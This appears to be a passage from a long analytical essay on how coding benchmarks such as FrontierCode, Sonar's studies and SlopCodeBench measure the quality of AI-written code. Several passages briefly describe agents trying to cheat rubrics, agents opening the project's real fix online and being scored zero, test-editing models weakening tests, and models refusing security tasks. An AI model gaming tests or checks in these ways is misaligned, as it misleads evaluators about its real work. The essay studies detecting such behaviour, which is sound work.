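Suppose the cloth shop's maintainer has two blockers: the form must reject negative quantities by every route, and the forty old tests must still pass. The other 30 of the 100 points are for keeping the check in one place (20) and for clear names (10). Patch A works and has clear names but repeats the check, so it scores 80%. Patches B and C score zero. If the maintainer had made repetition a blocker, patch A would score zero too.

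Now suppose two models each attempt ten tasks and clear every blocker on five, so both have a pass rate of 50%. The first model's five passing patches also meet all the other criteria, which gives it a score of 50%. The second model's passing patches earn only a third of the optional points, or 80% each, and its score is 40%. In general, if p is the pass rate and q is the average share of optional points that passing patches earn,

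$$\text{score} = p\,(0.70 + 0.30\,q)$$

The score is therefore always between 70% and 100% of the pass rate. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells automated code fixes, treats the score as the pass rate. It subtracts the best early score, 13.4%, from 100% and concludes that maintainers would reject 86.6% of the patches. On the version 2.0 scale, a score of 13.4% could correspond to a pass rate as high as 19%.

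Giving zero for any failed blocker also hides how close a patch came to passing. In a Hacker News discussion started by streamer45, one user pointed out that a patch that one comment would fix is very different from a patch by a model that is stuck. The user suggested having a second model act as the reviewer and measuring how much it has to contribute before the result is acceptable. swyx, a member of the FrontierCode team, replied that this would be harder to automate and that Cognition is more interested in agents that work unattended.

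### Which criteria run as tests

In the same discussion, swyx put the total at about 3,000 criteria and estimated that a language model judges roughly 60% of them. Programs check the rest. Hidden tests check that the code behaves as required and doesn't break existing functions. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) also describes three less common checks.

One check runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail. In the cloth shop example, a test that orders 3 metres passes with or without the fix, so it provides no evidence that the fix works. A test that orders −1 metres and expects an error fails on the old code. Any evaluator could easily adopt this check, but it isn't sufficient by itself, because a test can also fail on the old code simply by calling a function that didn't exist yet.

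Another check limits the patch's scope, including how many files and how much code it changes. Maintainers dislike reviewing cleanup they didn't request, even if it's correct.

The third deals with over-specific tests. A tool called mutagent lets a language model adapt the hidden tests to the function names and error messages in the agent's patch. A correct Pylint patch could then pass even though it lacked the get_annotation function. But a model that edits tests may also weaken them, as Aggarwal and Hu's experiment with loosened SWE-bench tests suggests.

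Functional tests can't detect violations of some standards, so a judge has to read the code to find them. Hyrax describes a C++ task in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote parts of a multi-line warning with the logging command LOG_WARNING() and other parts with std::cerr, which prints text directly. The program behaves the same either way, but if the project later changed how it handles its logs, part of the warning could end up somewhere else.

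### Calibrating the rubric

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a wrong patch past the rubric. The author then writes a correct patch that differs from the reference solution, to see whether the rubric is too rigid. Devin looks for further ways to cheat. Colleagues review each task over several rounds, and then a Cognition researcher checks it. The researchers also solve some randomly chosen tasks.

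This process can find false passes and false fails, but only the kinds that the author, the reviewers or Devin think of. To measure the judge's error rate on ordinary patches, an evaluator would also have maintainers grade a random sample of them and compare the maintainers' verdicts with the judge's on each criterion.

Small error rates matter because a patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Suppose a model judges ten blockers and wrongly fails a good patch on each one 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, 18% of good patches score zero (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 14 blockers, 25% do. An error on an optional criterion lowers the score by only a few points.

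### Thoroughness in version 2.0

Cognition released version 2.0 on 27 October 2026, with 43% more blocking criteria and a new emphasis on thoroughness. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) defines thoroughness criteria as unstated conditions for correctness that an agent can infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent fixes both.

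The cloth shop's issue mentions only "the order form", which customers can reach by three routes. A patch that changed only the desktop page would seem to do what the issue describes, but customers could still order −1 metres on their phones. It would be fair to fail this patch under the rule Specific Labs uses, because the agent could find the other routes by reading the code.

Cognition contrasts this with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of work done by typing commands, in which the agent has to build a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions specify which features to leave out, which unusual inputs the tests will cover and how much faster the new version must be (at least 5,000 times). An agent fails that task only if it can't do what the instructions describe, but it can also fail a FrontierCode task by misjudging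 what the maintainer wanted.

Thoroughness is part of functional correctness, since the customer with the phone would notice the fault immediately. Version 2.0 therefore measures functional correctness as well as code quality, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the code is untidy.

The new reference solutions differ from the project's own pull request in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in version 1.0, partly because Cognition's audits kept finding edge cases that the originals didn't handle. One audit found a security vulnerability in a project's released code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches, and the human patches behind FrontierCode might well lose points too. Without scores for those patches, a model's 45% can't be compared with human work.

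### Scores from June to November 2026

The first version had 150 tasks. The full set was called Extended, the hardest 100 Main and the hardest 50 Diamond. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. The best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K2.6, scored 37%, 16% and 3.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond but used as little as a quarter of the tokens that Opus 4.8 did. Later that month, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on Diamond, more than double Opus 4.8's score.

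In October, Cognition published scores for eight models on versions 1.1 and 2.0:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Rank | Version 2.0 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 1 | 45.5% | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 2 | 42.8% | 2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 3 | 23.9% | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 4 | 28.6% | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 5 | 26.3% | 4 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 6 | 24.3% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 7 | 17.7% | 8 |
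| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 8 | 19.3% | 7 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on version 2.0, the highest in its comparison. If the 70–100% scale applies, the model cleared all the blockers in between 49% and 70% of its attempts.

Small differences between these scores mean little. Version 2.0 has 132 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of up to 4.4 percentage points. When a Hacker News user asked why the June charts had no error bars, swyx replied that each of the 50 Diamond tasks had 20 to 40 criteria. Having many criteria per task doesn't reduce the error much, because they all apply to the same patch and one failed blocker cancels the rest.

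Cognition also runs each model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks, and reports its best score. This favours models with more levels. If a model has five equally good levels and each level's score has a random error of two points, the best score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. With two levels, it will be about 1.1 points too high. One reader noticed that Opus 4.8 had scored 8.2% at low effort and 5.9% at medium, which suggests that the random error is not negligible. According to swyx, internal analyses had found no meaningful effect on the rankings, though he acknowledged that readers would have to take this on trust.

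### SWE-2's fall from third to sixth

SWE-2 lost 26.1 points between the two versions and dropped three places, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost only 9 to 11 points each and stayed in front. SWE-2 may write code that works but doesn't meet maintainers' standards, though the drop alone doesn't prove it.

The comparison can't establish this, because Cognition changed the tasks as well as the criteria. The reference solutions in version 2.0 modify 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, in codebases that are 25% larger. The tasks come from 55% more repositories and include more kinds of work, such as security patches and performance improvements. SWE-2 may have struggled with any of these. To isolate the effect of the criteria, Cognition could grade the same patches with and without the thoroughness criteria.

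The drop in rank is also less dramatic than it looks. On version 1.1, six of the eight models scored within about six points of each other, so a small change could reorder them. On version 2.0, SWE-2 is only 0.4 points behind Muse Wonder and 4.7 behind Grok 4.7. Apart from SWE-2, the only models to change order were Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had been 0.3 points apart.

The clearer change is the wider gap between the top two models and the rest. GPT-6 Astra led the third-placed model by 3.3 points on version 1.1 and by 14.2 on version 2.0. A buyer using the older scores might have chosen almost any of the eight models on price, but would have had good reason to reconsider after seeing the newer scores in October.

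### Cognition's interests and a second implementation

Cognition sells coding agents and makes its own series of models, which includes SWE-2. It therefore chooses the tasks, approves the criteria and publishes the ranking for a benchmark that includes its own models. The results so far don't suggest favouritism. An earlier Cognition model, SWE-1.6, did badly on the first version, and SWE-2 lost more than most competitors when Cognition revised the benchmark. But a company can influence a benchmark without intending to, for instance by choosing the kinds of work its customers and engineers know best.

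Outsiders can't easily check the criteria, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from learning them in training. The Context argues that a benchmark based on subjective judgement especially needs outside audits. In June, swyx said the team planned to release the tasks, but as of November the 132 tasks in version 2.0 were still private.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does have access and runs its own implementation, FrontierCode-AA 2.0, with the same tasks, tests and rubrics as Cognition. It makes three attempts per task and uses GPT-6 Luna as the judge. The results make up a third of its Coding Agent Index. The rest comes from Terminal-Bench 4.1 and a set of questions about existing code.

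Agents in this version can use the internet, so some could find the project's real fix. A program scans the record of each run and gives a score of zero to any agent that opened the original pull request or downloaded the solution. Less certain cases, such as downloading files from a copy of the repository, go to a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI notes that Cognition already scored unfair internet use as zero in version 1.1.

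A run also scores zero if the model ends it by refusing on safety grounds, or if the provider still blocks it after up to ten retries. Some agents switch to another, often weaker, model after a refusal, and Artificial Analysis scores the finished work as usual. Since version 2.0 includes more security work, a model that refuses often could lose points without writing bad code. Artificial Analysis publishes refusal rates separately, so readers can judge how large this effect could be.

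A second implementation can reveal mistakes in how Cognition ran the models or a dependence on a particular judge, but not a badly chosen criterion, because both companies use the same rubrics. GPT-6 Luna judges patches from other OpenAI models, so it would be worth regrading a sample with a judge from another company.

### The claim of 81% fewer errors

Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode makes far fewer grading errors than competing benchmarks, but they describe the 81% reduction they report in two ways. In one passage, it is the reduction in the false-pass rate compared with SWE-Bench Pro. In another, it is the reduction in all misclassifications, including false fails, compared with "other leading benchmarks". Both could be true, but it would be a coincidence if both reductions were exactly 81%.

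They base the claim on an analysis of agents' runs, but they don't identify the people or models that decided which patches were truly wrong, or the standard used. If the standard was the maintainers' own rubric, FrontierCode would naturally agree with it more often than SWE-Bench Pro does.

The false-pass rate also depends on whether it is a share of all attempts or only of passing patches. Suppose 60% of attempts pass on one benchmark and 15% on another, and a tenth of the passing patches are wrong on each. False passes then make up 6% of attempts on the easier benchmark and 1.5% on the harder one, a 75% reduction, even though a pass is equally trustworthy on both. FrontierCode is much harder than SWE-Bench Pro, so its advantage could come partly from its difficulty.

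Hyrax mistakenly presents the 81% figure as validated by METR's study, which reviewed patches from SWE-bench Verified and came out three months before FrontierCode existed. The 81% figure is plausible, given how much work went into the rubrics and how many faults others have found in SWE-Bench Pro, but it is the developer's own estimate. An independent group could test it by having maintainers regrade random patches from both benchmarks without knowing the original verdicts.

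### How reliable model judges are

Written criteria make a judge's work easier. Two maintainers may disagree about whether to merge a patch, but they will probably agree on whether it uses LOG_WARNING() throughout. Someone still has to decide which criteria to include and which of them should be blockers, and The Context points out that different maintainers would have chosen differently.

Language models can do well on narrow questions of this kind. Aggarwal and Hu used a pair of models to find over-specific tests, and the pair caught most of the known cases with few false alarms. Judging whether a patch fits a project's design is harder, so the error rates may not be the same for that task.

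Artificial Analysis adapted SWE-Atlas-QnA, a set of questions about code, for its index. To get more consistent verdicts, it reworded 127 of the 1,306 grading criteria and had the judge vote five times on each criterion. If a judge is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five votes is right about 99% of the time. But if the judge misunderstands a criterion, it will probably make the same mistake in all five votes. Only a comparison with human graders can show whether repeated voting makes the verdicts more accurate as well as more consistent.

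### Which scores predict human preference

*Vibe Checker*, later renamed *SWE-IF* (2025), uses programs instead of model judges to check whether a model followed instructions about how to write code. It defines 30 types of instruction, each with its own checking program, and adds them to existing coding benchmarks. It tested 31 language models for both functional correctness and compliance with the instructions.

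A score that combined the two correlated better with human preference than the alternatives tested. Compliance was the main factor separating the models. This supports FrontierCode's premise that tests alone miss something people care about, and suggests that programs can detect part of it using few resources.

The models also struggled to follow several instructions at once, and the added instructions broke some of their code. The security prompts in SusVibes also reduced functional correctness, so an evaluator who adds style rules should rerun the functional tests.

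*SWE-IF* tests whether models follow stated instructions, but much of FrontierCode concerns unstated standards. Preferring one answer to another is also easier than deciding to maintain the code for years. A more direct test of FrontierCode would have maintainers decide as usual whether to merge a new set of patches, without seeing any rubric. If the rubric scores predicted those decisions no better than the pass rates did, the weights on the optional criteria would add little.

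## Measuring code quality with static analysis

Each FrontierCode rubric applies to only one task, whereas static analysis tools have general rules that can be applied to thousands of programs, so evaluators can compare many models with little effort. But the ranking of models can reverse depending on which tool the evaluator uses, whether they count issues in failed solutions, and whether they report issues per task or per line of code.

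### What the tools count

Pylint, a tool for Python, reports four main kinds of problem: convention (breaches of style, such as a badly formed name), refactoring (signs of needless complexity), warning (questionable code) and error (definite mistakes that may crash the program). Radon, also for Python, measures code instead of flagging problems. It counts lines, functions and comments, measures complexity, and computes a "maintainability index", which is higher for short, simple and well-commented code.

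SonarQube covers many languages and checks Java code against about 550 rules by default. It sorts issues into bugs, security vulnerabilities and code smells, which are signs of poor structure in code that may work correctly. It gives each issue a severity, from minor to blocker. For example, opening a file and never closing it is a blocker bug, while an empty class is a minor code smell.

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code, which is usually the number of decision points plus one. Suppose the cloth shop checks each order with this function:

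```python
def check_length(metres, minimum):
    if metres < 0:
        return "negative"
    if metres < minimum:
        return "too short"
    return "ok"
```

A function with two decisions has a cyclomatic complexity of 3. SonarQube also calculates cognitive complexity, which gives extra weight to nested decisions because they are harder to follow. Two "if" statements in a row score 2, but one inside the other scores 3. Their cyclomatic complexity is 3 in both cases.

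If a model left out both checks and wrote only the last line, the complexity would fall to 1, the lowest possible value, and the shop would accept an order for −1 metres. Code with low complexity can also be slow or wasteful. In the C# study by Ghalandarian and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the simplest programs, with an average complexity of 2.47 against GPT-4's 5.16. But its programs typically used 13 times as much memory as GPT-4's, and one ran for over four minutes, about 2,500 times as long as the next slowest program for that task.

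A high complexity score may only mean that the task was hard. When Ghalandarian and colleagues compared the complexity of the models' code task by task, the correlations between models ranged from 0.63 to 0.69 (1 would be perfect agreement). Tasks that needed many branches made every model's code more complex, so evaluators should compare models' code complexity only on the same tasks.

### Sonar's five models

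In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) gave five models the same 4,442 Java tasks and ran SonarQube on every answer. All three work for Sonar, which sells SonarQube. The models are now out of date, but the study is still a good example because they published enough figures to calculate the results in several ways. The columns below for lines and issues per task are the study's totals divided by 4,442.

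| Model | Tests passed | Lines per task | Issues per task | Issues per passing task | Issues per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.04% | 83 | 1.63 | 2.11 | 19.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.46% | 65 | 1.48 | 2.04 | 22.82 |
| GPT-4o | 69.67% | 47 | 1.23 | 1.77 | 26.08 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.47% | 44 | 1.16 | 1.89 | 26.20 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.43% | 27 | 0.88 | 1.45 | 32.45 |

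Across all five models, the better a model did on the tests, the fewer issues it had per thousand lines of code and the more it had per passing task. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the tests and OpenCoder-8B did worst. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about three times as much code as OpenCoder-8B but had less than twice as many issues, so it had more issues per task but fewer per line.

Sabra and colleagues concluded that a model's test results did not correlate with the quality of its code. But their figures for five models show two fairly strong correlations in opposite directions. Models with higher pass rates tended to have more issues per passing task (a correlation of 0.78) but fewer issues per thousand lines (−0.89). The data therefore don't show that test results and quality are unrelated, because the direction of the relationship depends on how issues are counted. Five models are too few to establish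 either pattern, and the bottom two were only about six tested tasks apart.

### How 2.11 issues per passing task came about

The abstract describes the measure as the number of issues in solutions that passed the tests. The calculation was different. SonarQube found 7,225 issues in all of Claude Sonnet 4's code, including the solutions that failed. Sabra and colleagues divided this by 77.04% of the 4,442 tasks:

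$$\frac{7{,}225}{0.7704 \times 4{,}442} = \frac{7{,}225}{3{,}422} = 2.11$$

Including issues from failed solutions can badly distort the number of issues per passing task. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 with no issues in the code and fails the other 50 with two issues each. The result is two issues per passing task, although the passing solutions have none.

The number of passing tasks is also an extrapolation. Sonar's *The Coding Personalities of Leading LLMs* (2025), a report on the same data, shows that only 543 of the tasks had tests: 158 from a Java version of HumanEval and 385 from a Java version of MBPP. The other 3,899 came from ComplexCodeEval, a collection based on open-source projects, and nobody tested those answers. Pass rates can vary greatly between collections. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 95.57% of the HumanEval tasks but 69.43% of the MBPP ones. If it had solved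 only 40% of the untested tasks, it would have had 3.65 issues per passing task.

The method also changes the ranking slightly. GPT-4o had more issues per task than Llama 3.2 90B, but it gets the better score because it passed more tests and its issues are divided by that larger number. Sonar could have avoided both problems by counting only the issues in solutions that had passed a test, though that would have left out at least 88% of the code.

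### Issues per task or issues per line

The number of issues per task is a better guide than the number per line to how much work someone will have to do. Issues per line, or issue density, lets an evaluator compare programs of different sizes, but adding unnecessary code improves it. A 20-line program with two issues has a density of 100 per thousand lines. Adding 20 clean lines that do nothing useful lowers the density to 50, although both issues remain and there is twice as much code to read.

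Sonar has drawn opposite conclusions about small models from issues per passing task and from issue density, the number of issues per line of code. Sabra and colleagues used the first measure and wrote that smaller models sometimes produce cleaner code. *The Coding Personalities of Leading LLMs*, published a month earlier, used density and called OpenCoder-8B, the smallest of the five models, "a technical debt machine". Sonar's *Evaluation Pipeline*, which explains the company's current leaderboard, describes dividing by lines of code as the fair way to compare models. The pipeline still takes the pass rate only from HumanEval and MBPP.

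Two later Claude models show how much this choice matters when test results stay the same. Sarkar, in *Claude Opus 4.7*, a Sonar blog post, reported that Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, both passed about 82.5% of the tests, but Opus 4.7 wrote 40% less code. Its density was 24.10 issues per thousand lines. Sonar's *The intelligence paradox* had given Opus 4.6 a density of 18.33. By that measure the code became 31% worse, but the total number of issues fell from roughly 10,400 to 8,100. (Sonar revises its figures from time to time, so these totals are approximate.)

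In August, Sonar (2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with Opus 4.8. Opus 5 passed 88.6% of the tests, up from 82.9%, but wrote 2.3 times as much code for the same tasks. Bugs fell from 672 to 576 per million lines, while the total number of bugs doubled from 263 to 528. Sonar reported both figures and warned that bug density makes a model look better if it writes more code than the task needs. Neither figure shows whether the extra code was needed. Opus 5 also wrote more comments and divided its code into more functions, which may have made the code easier to maintain.

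The measures sometimes agree on which model is better. Sonar found that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had 3.90 issues per passing task, nearly double the figure for Claude Sonnet 4, which also passed more tests and wrote less code. Sonar's *How to choose your LLM without ruining your Java code* ranks Claude Opus 4.5 first for tests passed (83.62%) and calls its density of 15.15 issues per thousand lines "the safest". But Sarkar's *New data on code quality* reports that Opus 4.5 wrote 639,465 lines, which at that density would contain about 9,700 issues. Gemini 3 Pro passed almost as many tests (81.72%) with less than half as much code, but had the highest issue density of the recent models. A team that reads every line before merging might still prefer Gemini because it would have less code to review.

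Code smells made up 90–93% of the issues for all five models in the 2025 study, so the total issue count mostly measures smells. A single rule can also add many issues to the count. OpenCoder-8B broke the rule against empty classes 661 times, or 17% of all its issues. The prompt asked for code that would compile on its own, and a model may have to write empty stand-ins for the parts of a project it can't see. If so, the rule partly penalises the model for following instructions.

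Sonar also benefits from the conclusion that AI-written code needs static analysis, though this doesn't make its counts wrong. The study analysed no human solutions to the same tasks, so it can't show whether programmers would have produced fewer issues than the models' 2.11 per passing task or 19.48 per thousand lines.

### 73 models on competition problems

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud et al., 2026) avoided the main problems with Sonar's calculation. It had test results for 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for LiveCodeBench, a collection of short competition problems. It ran Pylint, Radon and SonarQube on all the programs, repeated the analysis with only the correct ones, and then divided the results for those by program length.

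Models that solved more problems tended to write longer and more complex code, with more style and refactoring findings. Correct programs were longer than incorrect ones on average, but had a better maintainability index and fewer SonarQube maintainability issues. Huang and colleagues suggest that some incorrect programs were short because the models left them unfinished.

That explanation fits some models better than others. The study gives detailed figures for the best model from each of ten organisations. On hard problems, Mistral-Large's correct solutions averaged 32 lines of code and all its attempts averaged 26, so its failures were shorter. For eight of the other nine models, correct solutions were shorter than failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, averaged 39 lines when it was correct and 46 overall. The difference across all 73 models may therefore be largely because strong models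 write more code and also pass more often. Correct solutions may be shorter within a model because the problems it solved were easier and needed less code.

Models still differed widely when only correct solutions were counted, so unfinished programs don't explain all of the differences. Dividing findings by code length changed the effect of difficulty. Qwen3-235B's correct solutions averaged 5.19 Pylint findings on easy problems and 13.87 on hard ones, but findings per hundred lines fell from 45.68 to 33.78. Its solutions to hard problems had more findings in total because they were longer.

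OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's code, by contrast, had between 83 and 95 warnings per hundred lines at every difficulty level. A rate this steady and this close to one per line suggests a single repeated habit, such as unusual indentation, which a formatter could correct automatically. Code with a tenth as many warnings could be much harder to fix if they concerned the program's design.

The tools can also disagree about the same programs. The following figures are for correct solutions to hard problems.

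| Model | Pylint findings per program | Pylint findings per 100 lines | SonarQube maintainability issues per program | SonarQube maintainability issues per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 12.36 | 45.31 | 0.85 | 3.13 |
| Mistral-Large | 10.23 | 31.67 | 2.77 | 8.57 |

Mistral-Large's code had fewer issues than Claude Opus 4's according to Pylint but more according to SonarQube, both per program and per line. Most of the issues Pylint found in Claude's code were convention violations, which SonarQube may not count. The models solved different sets of hard problems, so neither tool's results compare them fairly, but that doesn't explain why the tools disagree.

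Comments can raise Radon's maintainability index whether or not they are accurate or useful, which makes scores harder to interpret. On correct solutions to hard problems, o3 scored 60.50 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 40.70. DeepSeek-R1's programs were slightly longer and more complex, but the bigger difference was that o3 wrote almost 12 lines of comments per program and DeepSeek-R1 wrote practically none.

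When Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis on HumanEval with 29 of the models, functional correctness and code quality rose together more often. Better models had fewer Pylint findings, higher maintainability scores and less tendency to write longer code. HumanEval's problems are simpler, so correct solutions may rarely need much structure. SonarQube found almost no security issues in either benchmark, but neither is a good test of security because competition problems rarely involve passwords, files or databases.

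### The weakest model with the best structure

*Beyond Pass Rate* (Arefin, 2026) reports the most extreme disagreement between functional correctness and code quality. It tested nine open models on 2,707 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, in up to 12 languages, and used LeetCode's own system to check the answers. Stable-Code 3B had the highest structural quality score, 0.588 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an average correctness of 0.7%. The most successful model, Yi-Coder 9B, had an average correctness of 23.6% and a structural score of 0.519.

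Across all nine models in this study, the correlation between correctness and the structural score is −0.11, so the two look unrelated. Without Stable-Code 3B, the correlation is 0.58. That model almost never solves the problem, yet it can easily write short functions with few branches. Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the apparent lack of a relationship depends on including one model too weak to use in practice.

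The models ranked differently again on Arefin's second measure of quality, which was how often their code passed a linter, a static analysis tool that checks for simple faults and breaches of style. Gemma 2 27B came first with 86.6%, closely followed by Yi-Coder with 85.7%, so Yi-Coder did well on both function and style. Qwen2.5 14B was nearly as good as Yi-Coder on function (22.2%), but only 49.3% of its code passed the linter. Across all models, most of the warnings were about commands that print or log text. These are often left over from debugging, and a programmer can usually delete them in seconds.

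### Does r = 0.075 mean that correctness and quality are unrelated?

Ghalandarian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.075 between correctness and a composite quality score across 340 C# solutions, and concluded that the two are "empirically orthogonal", or unrelated. However, only 16 of the solutions failed any part of their tests. When nearly every solution is correct, correctness can explain little of the variation in quality, a problem statisticians call restricted range.

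One can estimate how much this matters by treating each solution as either right or wrong. If correct solutions were better written than incorrect ones by a full standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), the correlation would be about 0.45 with half of the solutions correct, but only 0.21 with 16 failures in 340. A correlation of 0.075 is compatible with correct code being about a third of a standard deviation better, but also with no difference at all, because 16 failures are too few to distinguish the two.

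The composite score has another flaw, which Ghalandarian and colleagues acknowledge. Correctness makes up a fifth of the score, so comparing the two partly compares correctness with itself, which raises the correlation. The correlation between correctness and the other four parts must therefore be below 0.075, and could be negative. The researchers plan to repeat the calculation with correctness removed from the score.

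Including correctness in the quality score also exaggerates another of their findings, that GPT-4's quality "collapses" when it fails. GPT-4's average quality score was 39.51 on the tasks it solved and 22.44 on the six it failed, a difference of about 17 points. On those six tasks, it failed about half the assertions on average. If the composite score counts correctness in direct proportion, the failed assertions alone would account for about 10 of the 17 points.

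The paper also describes a "complete reversal" between the models' rankings on correctness and quality, but Gemini 1.5 Pro came first on correctness and second on quality, and GPT-4 came fourth on correctness and third on quality. All four models were old by the time the study appeared in 2026, as was HumanEval, the source of its tasks. A better test would use tasks that models solve about half the time and a quality score that leaves out correctness.

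### When to rely on a static measure

Static analysis is most useful for finding specific faults in specific code. A warning that a program never closes a file gives the programmer something to check and fix, regardless of the total number of issues. Static analysis is also useful for choosing between two working patches for the same task. For example, a tool that detects duplicated code could flag patch A's three copies of the check, if they are long enough.

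To rank two models, the evaluator should compare them on tasks that both solved, as CodeAssay does, and report the number of issues per task alongside the amount of code. Listing the rules that produce the most issues would show whether a difference comes from poor design or from leftover print statements. If the order of the models changes with the denominator or the tool, the evaluator should report that instead of choosing one order.

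Some results hold under every method of counting. In Sonar's 2025 study, blocker bugs rose from 25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 58 for Claude Sonnet 4. They more than doubled per task and rose by 80% per thousand lines, and the newer model's better pass rate is far too small to offset this. Nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4's blocker bugs came from one mistake, as SonarQube flagged 54 cases in which the model had failed to close a file or other resource. A team could tell the model to close its files, then run the same rule again to see if the instruction had worked.

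Even a consistent count of issues doesn't measure how much trouble the flagged code will cause. An unclosed file rarely matters in a program that runs for a second, but it can eventually bring down a server that runs for months. To learn whether static measures predict later failures, researchers have to follow the code as people or agents change it.

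## Measuring what the code costs to change later

A static analysis warning is a prediction that code will be hard to change. Researchers can test it by asking someone to change the code. For patch A, the change would be to apply the cloth shop's new minimum order. If an agent updates two copies of the check but misses the third, the duplication has caused a fault that a test can detect. If the agent finds all three within a minute, the duplication has added almost no work.

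The result depends on which change comes next, and an agent can fail a later task because the task is hard, even if the inherited code is excellent. A fair test therefore needs many different changes and, ideally, applies each one to two versions of the code.

### Agents that extend their own code

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 programming problems that grow in stages, called checkpoints. Each problem has three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool searches Python files for exact text and simple patterns. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python throughout its first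 version will have a lot to rewrite at later checkpoints.

At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new description and its own code from the previous checkpoint. It starts a new session, without its reasoning from earlier sessions. The description specifies the program's input and output but leaves the internal design to the agent. The agent never sees the tests. In SWE-bench, agents always start from code that people wrote, so they never have to build on their own earlier design decisions.

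Orlanski and colleagues report three solve rates:

- The strict rate counts a checkpoint as solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints.
- The isolated rate ignores the earlier tests and requires only that the program pass all the new ones.
- The core rate requires only the new tests for behaviour that the description states or shows.

The strict rate can count one mistake many times. If an agent introduces a bug at the second checkpoint and never repairs it, every later checkpoint fails, even if all the new features work. The core rate is the most lenient because it leaves out hidden edge cases and error handling. GPT 5.5's best run scored 14.8% on the strict rate, 28.1% on the isolated rate and 66.8% on the core rate. No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem.

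### Structural erosion and verbosity

The benchmark also has two measures of quality. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. To calculate it, Orlanski and colleagues give each function a "mass", which is its cyclomatic complexity (CC) multiplied by the square root of its number of lines:

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

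$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\text{total mass of functions with CC above 10}}{\text{total mass of all functions}}$$

Suppose a program has three functions, with complexities of 20, 5 and 4 and lengths of 100, 25 and 16 lines. Their masses are 20 × 10 = 200, 5 × 5 = 25 and 4 × 4 = 16. Only the first has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 200/241, or 0.83. If a programmer split that function into three, with complexities of 7, 7 and 8, erosion would fall to zero. The program would still make the same decisions, and someone changing it might have to read all three new functions to follow them.

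Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns the researchers consider wasteful, such as a variable used only once. Patch A's three copies of a simple check would raise verbosity but not erosion.

The table gives results for six of the 15 models.

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
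| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

GPT 5.5 had the highest strict rate of all 15 models and the lowest erosion and verbosity. GPT 5.4 and Kimi K2.6 each solved 21 checkpoints under the strict rule, but Kimi's code was much more eroded and verbose. GPT 5.4 also had higher isolated and core rates, so the two models differed in functional correctness as well as code quality, and the strict rate alone shows neither difference.

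Across the 15 models, strict rate and erosion have a correlation of −0.47, so models that solved more tended to write less eroded code. Without GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5, the correlation is 0.10, so among the other 13 models the strict rate barely predicts how eroded the code is.

### Does erosion predict trouble?

Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoint in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In a problem called "forge", Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 while its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, the function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the agent never wrote a shared helper for them.

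The average core rate across the models also fell, from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. The deteriorating code may have caused this, or the later checkpoints may have been harder. No experiment separated the two explanations by giving agents the same late checkpoints with clean code to start from.

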